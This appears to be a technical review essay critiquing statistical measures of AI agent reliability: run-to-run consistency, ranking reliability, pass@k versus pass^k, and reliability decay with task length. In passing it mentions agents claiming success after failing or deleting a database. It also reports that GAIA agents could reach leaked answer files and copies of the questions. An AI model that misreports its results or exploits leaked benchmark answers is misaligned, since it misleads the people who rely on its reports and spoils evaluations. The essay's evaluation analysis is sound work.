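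According to the standard-error formula, the four extra runs reduced the error from 2.1 points to 1.0 for these 87 tasks, but only from 4.6 to 4.2 for similar tasks in general.

Five runs are also too few to say reliably which tasks are unstable. In this first round, the results of 22 of the 87 tasks (25%) changed between pass, partial credit and fail. The researchers then repeated 50 of the same tasks with the same configuration, and the results of 23 (46%) changed. Even if those 50 included all 22 tasks that changed in the first round, at least one more changed in the second. Some tasks that rarely give a different result probably looked stable in the first round by luck, but the gap is large enough that something in the test conditions may have changed as well.

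On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, the same researchers used five runs per task from five newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of tasks had both passes and failures. Of 180 tasks passed on the first run, 68 had at least one failure in the other four.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) groups runs by configuration instead of by task. The agents had to find and use specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the model size. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks.

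On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% came from differences between configurations. So a developer who tries two prompts once each could easily pick the worse one. Higher-scoring configurations varied less, and the information in the prompt had the largest effect on the score, so better instructions may improve both accuracy and reliability.

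### Whether a ranking would repeat

Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of rankings instead of agents. Their formula has the same form as the ICC, but the variance that counts as signal is between agents, not between tasks. A task that is equally hard for everyone doesn't affect the ranking, so its difficulty drops out. For ranking models with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability is

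$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ reflects models that do unusually well on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ reflects models that suit particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance.

The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models alone had reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841, because a different scaffold could change which model ranked higher.

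More tasks wouldn't solve this, because the $\sigma_{MA}^2$ term shrinks only when testers add scaffolds. Even with unlimited tasks of the same kind, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task web browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks should help more, raising the projected reliability for general agent ability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

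A ranking of agents can be reliable even when the agents are not. Suppose three agents pass each task at random, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After one run of 40 tasks, the reliability of their ranking would be about 0.93, although none of them gives steady results. Agents A and B would repeat every result exactly, but a leaderboard of A, B and C would have a reliability of zero no matter how many tasks and runs the testers added, because all three have the same true score.

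The leaderboard data contain few repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task. Hardy and colleagues therefore can't separate instability from the effects of particular combinations of task, model and scaffold, so $\sigma_e^2$ includes both. A system could keep its rank while passing a different set of tasks on each run.

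## Princeton's reliability profile and tests on longer tasks

An agent that passes the same tasks every time can still be hard to rely on. It may fail when a user rewords the request, claim success when it has failed, or delete a database. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, proposed reporting reliability separately from accuracy, as a profile with four dimensions:

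- *Consistency* is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* is how rarely it breaks set rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

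"Reliability" here means much more than getting the same result each time, which is only one part of consistency. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The group reports safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) starts from engineers' classical definition of reliability, the probability that a system does its job for a stated period under stated conditions. By that definition, Agent A is unreliable in any job that includes level-3 tasks, no matter how consistently it fails them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition can't yet apply to agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure or which tasks an agent will face. They offer their measures as a working substitute.

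### Three kinds of consistency

The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and costs. *Outcome consistency*, written $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over all $T$ tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of $K$ runs of task $t$ that passed. A task scores 1 if its runs all pass or all fail, and 0 if half of them pass. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04.

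Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1-4p(1-p)$, outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the instability, apart from sampling error. Agents A and B therefore score 1 and Agent C scores 0. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, because steady failure counts as consistent.

With few runs, the score is too high. The observed pass rate has a variance of $p(1-p)/K$, so

$$E\big[(2\hat p-1)^2\big] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

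Agent C scores 0.125 on average with eight runs and 0.2 with five, although its true value is zero. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard, the measure is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate the agent's underlying behaviour. That is a legitimate choice, but scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable as a result.

Replacing $C_{\text{out}}$ with $1-\frac{K}{K-1}(1-C_{\text{out}})$ removes the bias. The corrected score equals $2q-1$, where $q$ is the share of pairs of runs that agree, averaged over tasks. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses similar unbiased averages over pairs, mainly to compare an agent's answers to reworded versions of a prompt.

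The first version of the Princeton paper used a different formula, which divided the variance of each task's runs by the largest variance possible at that task's own success rate. Any task with mixed results then scored zero, so the measure only counted the tasks on which all runs agreed. After four readers pointed this out, the group changed the formula to divide by 0.25 instead, which made the scale smooth. The group attributes the mistake to the variance estimator, but changing the estimator alone wouldn't have helped, because the ratio would then be exactly 1 for every task with mixed results.

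Of the two measures for actions, one compares how often an agent used each type of action in different runs, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, and next time runs the test first, then reads and edits. The frequencies are identical, so the first measure is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the second is 0.33. On the tracker, agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for frequencies and 0.58 to 0.78 for order.

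Cost consistency is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as time and money. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two other measures depend on how many attempts a user makes. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed:

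$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^k$$

| Agent | One trial | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The gap between the two measures is zero for an agent whose results never vary. With two trials, the gap on each task is $1-(1-p)^2-p^2 = 2p(1-p)$, which is twice the instability. Neither measure distinguishes A from B, and outcome consistency doesn't either.

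Pass^k has to be calculated from the results on each task. Raising the average score to the power $k$ would give B a pass^8 of 0.004, although B repeats every success. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4o on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The model passed 61% of single trials but succeeded eight times out of eight only 25% of the time. (The paper labels the second figure pass@8, which can't be lower than the single-trial rate.) If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be 2%, and if its results never varied, its pass^8 would be 61%. The reported 25% lies between these, so GPT-4o must be more consistent on some tasks than on others.

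Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar mixture in the tests by Sediqin and colleagues, with a single-trial pass rate of 19.3% and a pass^5 of 13.8%.

When $k$ equals the number of runs, pass^k gives seven successes out of eight the same score as none. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds two tests to compare an agent under two settings. McNemar's test counts the tasks that the agent solves in every run under one setting but not the other. The Wilcoxon test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect a rise from two successes to six.

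### The Princeton experiment

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The agents attempted the 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The group left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. In further runs, the group reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

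Twenty-six tasks give only a rough measure of consistency. Suppose all five runs agree on 60% of tasks, and the rest divide evenly between 4–1 and 3–2 splits. The outcome consistency is then 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.08 when used as an estimate for similar tasks. With the same pattern on GAIA's 165 questions, the standard error would be about 0.03.

Errors in the test can also distort the scores. When the group put the faulty airline tasks back in, most agents scored lower on predictability, because confident correct answers were counted as confident mistakes. Consistency scores showed no regular pattern of change. An agent that fails a misgraded task every time is still scored as perfectly consistent on it.

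On GAIA, the group found three ways for agents to find the answers or learn which benchmark they were taking, including a file containing the correct answer and websites hosting copies of the questions. An agent that found the answer this way in some runs but not others would look unstable. The group blocked these routes for the final version.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In *New Paper*, a post announcing the study, they predict that reliability will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately.

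On the tracker's current leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The table gives averages for three groups of agents.

| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 44–71% | 8 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

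Outcome consistency is lowest in the middle group. The formula gives a reason to expect this, because the variance of a pass/fail result is largest when success and failure are equally likely. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its true outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64, even though its accuracy rises throughout. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%.

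The same effect could explain why small models are often as consistent as large ones. The group suggests that large models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. But a small model that fails most tasks every time would also score high on consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues come close to testing this with GAIA's three difficulty levels. They expected consistency to be lowest on medium tasks, but for most models it rose or fell steadily with difficulty. That doesn't rule out the effect, because a model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 75% to 55% should become steadily less consistent, and one that drops from 45% to 25% to 10% should become steadily more consistent. Only a model whose accuracy crosses 50% near the middle level should be least consistent on medium tasks.

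The corrected formula for outcome consistency always divides by 0.25, so it doesn't control for accuracy. The paper still describes its measures as independent of accuracy, and an appendix still describes the old formula, which divided by the maximum variance possible at a given accuracy.

One way to control for accuracy is to divide the average instability by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, the total variance for an agent with mean performance $\bar p$. The result is 1 minus the intraclass correlation. After correcting for the five runs, instability makes up about 47% of the total variance in the tracker's lowest group, 42% in the middle group and 29% in the top group. These shares are rough because each agent's scores appear to combine two benchmarks, but they suggest that the four strongest agents are steadier than the rest, even after accounting for accuracy.

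Predictability has the opposite problem, because accuracy raises it. The measure is $1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(c_t-y_t)^2$, where $c_t$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y_t$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent that always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.35 at 20% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, although its stated confidence is no better at distinguishing passes from fails. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents on the leaderboard.

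Partly for this reason, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents. Reliability rises by about 0.026 for every 10 percentage points of accuracy. Whether this means reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the two scales compare. The least accurate agent already has a reliability of 0.69, so it could gain at most 0.31, and the definitions don't make a tenth of a point on one scale equivalent to a tenth on the other.

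The group answers a related objection, that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They reply that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that below that level two equally accurate models can behave quite differently. Their data support this. One agent with 50.3% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.55, while another with 52.8% accuracy has 0.73. This shows that consistency is separate from accuracy, but not that it has improved too slowly. They also acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from capability is one of several.

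A fairer test would compare older and newer models at similar success rates, which requires results for each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the US standards agency, recommends that evaluators publish the variance between runs for each task. That would show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks, and would make the comparison between older and newer models possible.

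### Repeated trials at four task lengths

Khanal and colleagues measured difficulty by task length, which the Princeton study doesn't do. They sorted 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time, each with 33 tasks in each of three domains (software engineering, web research and document processing). Ten openly available models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, yielding 23,392 completed attempts.

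They define a *reliability decay curve* as pass^k plotted against task length. If an agent's results never vary between trials, this curve is the same as its characteristic curve, and instability lowers it. But they publish only single-trial pass rates, so the curves they call reliability decay are ordinary characteristic curves. The main table doesn't seem to use the repeated trials, because every pass rate is a whole number of tasks out of 99 and the margins of error match 99 trials, not 297.

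The next table gives the average pass rate over the ten models with the simpler scaffold, followed by the average partial-credit score in each domain.

| Human time | Pass rate | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

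Scores on software tasks halve, while those on document tasks hardly change. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

The limits on each attempt may also have lowered the scores on long tasks. The researchers stopped any attempt that used more than 120,000 input tokens to catch stuck agents, but this could also have cut off agents that were making progress. In an earlier trial run, three free models reached their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their pass rates by up to 15%.

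Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent risk of failure. They predict a model's success on medium tasks by squaring its short-task pass rate, and on long tasks by raising it to the fourth power. Their two examples fall below these predictions, but eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks. The fourth power is also low, given that long tasks take people 30 to 120 minutes and short tasks take up to 5. If long tasks were 20 times as long as short ones, Qwen3 30B would succeed on 0.4% of them at a constant failure rate, but it succeeded on 22%.

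They recommend splitting long tasks into short parts, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to its short-task rate of 92.9%. That estimate holds only if a single part has to succeed. With four parts that must all succeed, the chance of success is $0.929^4 = 74.5\%$, so splitting lowers the success rate unless someone can check and retry each part.

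### A variance ratio that repeats the pass rates

Their second measure, the *variance amplification factor*, divides the variance of a model's results on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. They interpret it as showing whether longer tasks make a model's results vary more between runs. But the definition takes the variance across tasks, so it mixes differences between tasks with differences between runs of the same task.

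It also adds very little information beyond the pass rates, because the last column below is $p(1-p)$ for the longer tasks divided by $p(1-p)$ for the shorter ones.

| Model | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks | Published factor | From pass rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
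| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The four strongest models have the highest factors, which Khanal and colleagues call a signature of capability. They advise users to prefer models with a high factor as well as a high pass rate on long tasks. They are wrong to recommend a high factor, because a model's factor can rise when it passes fewer long tasks. A model that passes 94% of shorter tasks and 82% of longer ones has a factor of about 2.6. If it passed only 60% of the longer ones, its factor would rise to 4.3, and if it passed them all, its factor would be zero.

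### Rankings on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues report that models rank differently on capability and reliability. Their capability rank orders the models by performance on the shortest tasks, and their reliability rank orders them by performance on the longest. Both ranks use single-trial pass rates, so the comparison is actually between capability on easy and hard tasks.

Between the shortest and longest tasks, GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place (94.9%) to fourth (66.7%), while Mistral Small 3.2 rose from eighth to fifth. The clearest change is between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, which passed 75.8% and 74.7% of the shortest tasks but 34.3% and 54.5% of the longest. The 20-point gap on the longest tasks is too large to be sampling error. GLM's first place is weak evidence that it was better than the other top models, because the top four were within 2 percentage points of each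 other on the shortest tasks, with margins of error of 4 to 5 points. The same four models lead both rankings, which have a rank correlation of 0.81.

The differences between domains are more striking. On the two longer groups, Llama 3.3 70B passed 68.2% of the web research tasks but only 12.1% of the software tasks, and domain accounts for about 23% of the variance in its results there. Since every length group has the same mix of domains, this variance is task scatter, as in Agent B. Kimi K2.5 passed between 79% and 84% of the tasks in each domain, so domain explains almost none of its variance.

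### What the design could separate

The experiment included repeated trials of many tasks at several difficulty levels, which is enough to split the variance into difficulty, task scatter and instability. The published pass rates are only enough to calculate the share due to difficulty. For the ten models, differences between the four length groups account for 3% to 20% of the total variance, so none of the models is much like Agent A on this difficulty scale. The remaining 80% or more combines task scatter and instability. The domain results show that some of it is task scatter, but the paper doesn't report how much.

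Three trials per task would be enough to find out. The unbiased estimate of the instability would then be one third of the share of tasks with mixed results. C, for example, would have mixed results on three-quarters of its tasks, which gives the correct value of 0.25. For a group of 99 tasks, the standard error would be less than 0.02. Subtracting the instability and the variance between length groups from the total would leave the task scatter, which would still include errors in the estimated human times. Khanal and colleagues would only need to add the number of tasks with mixed results for each model and length.
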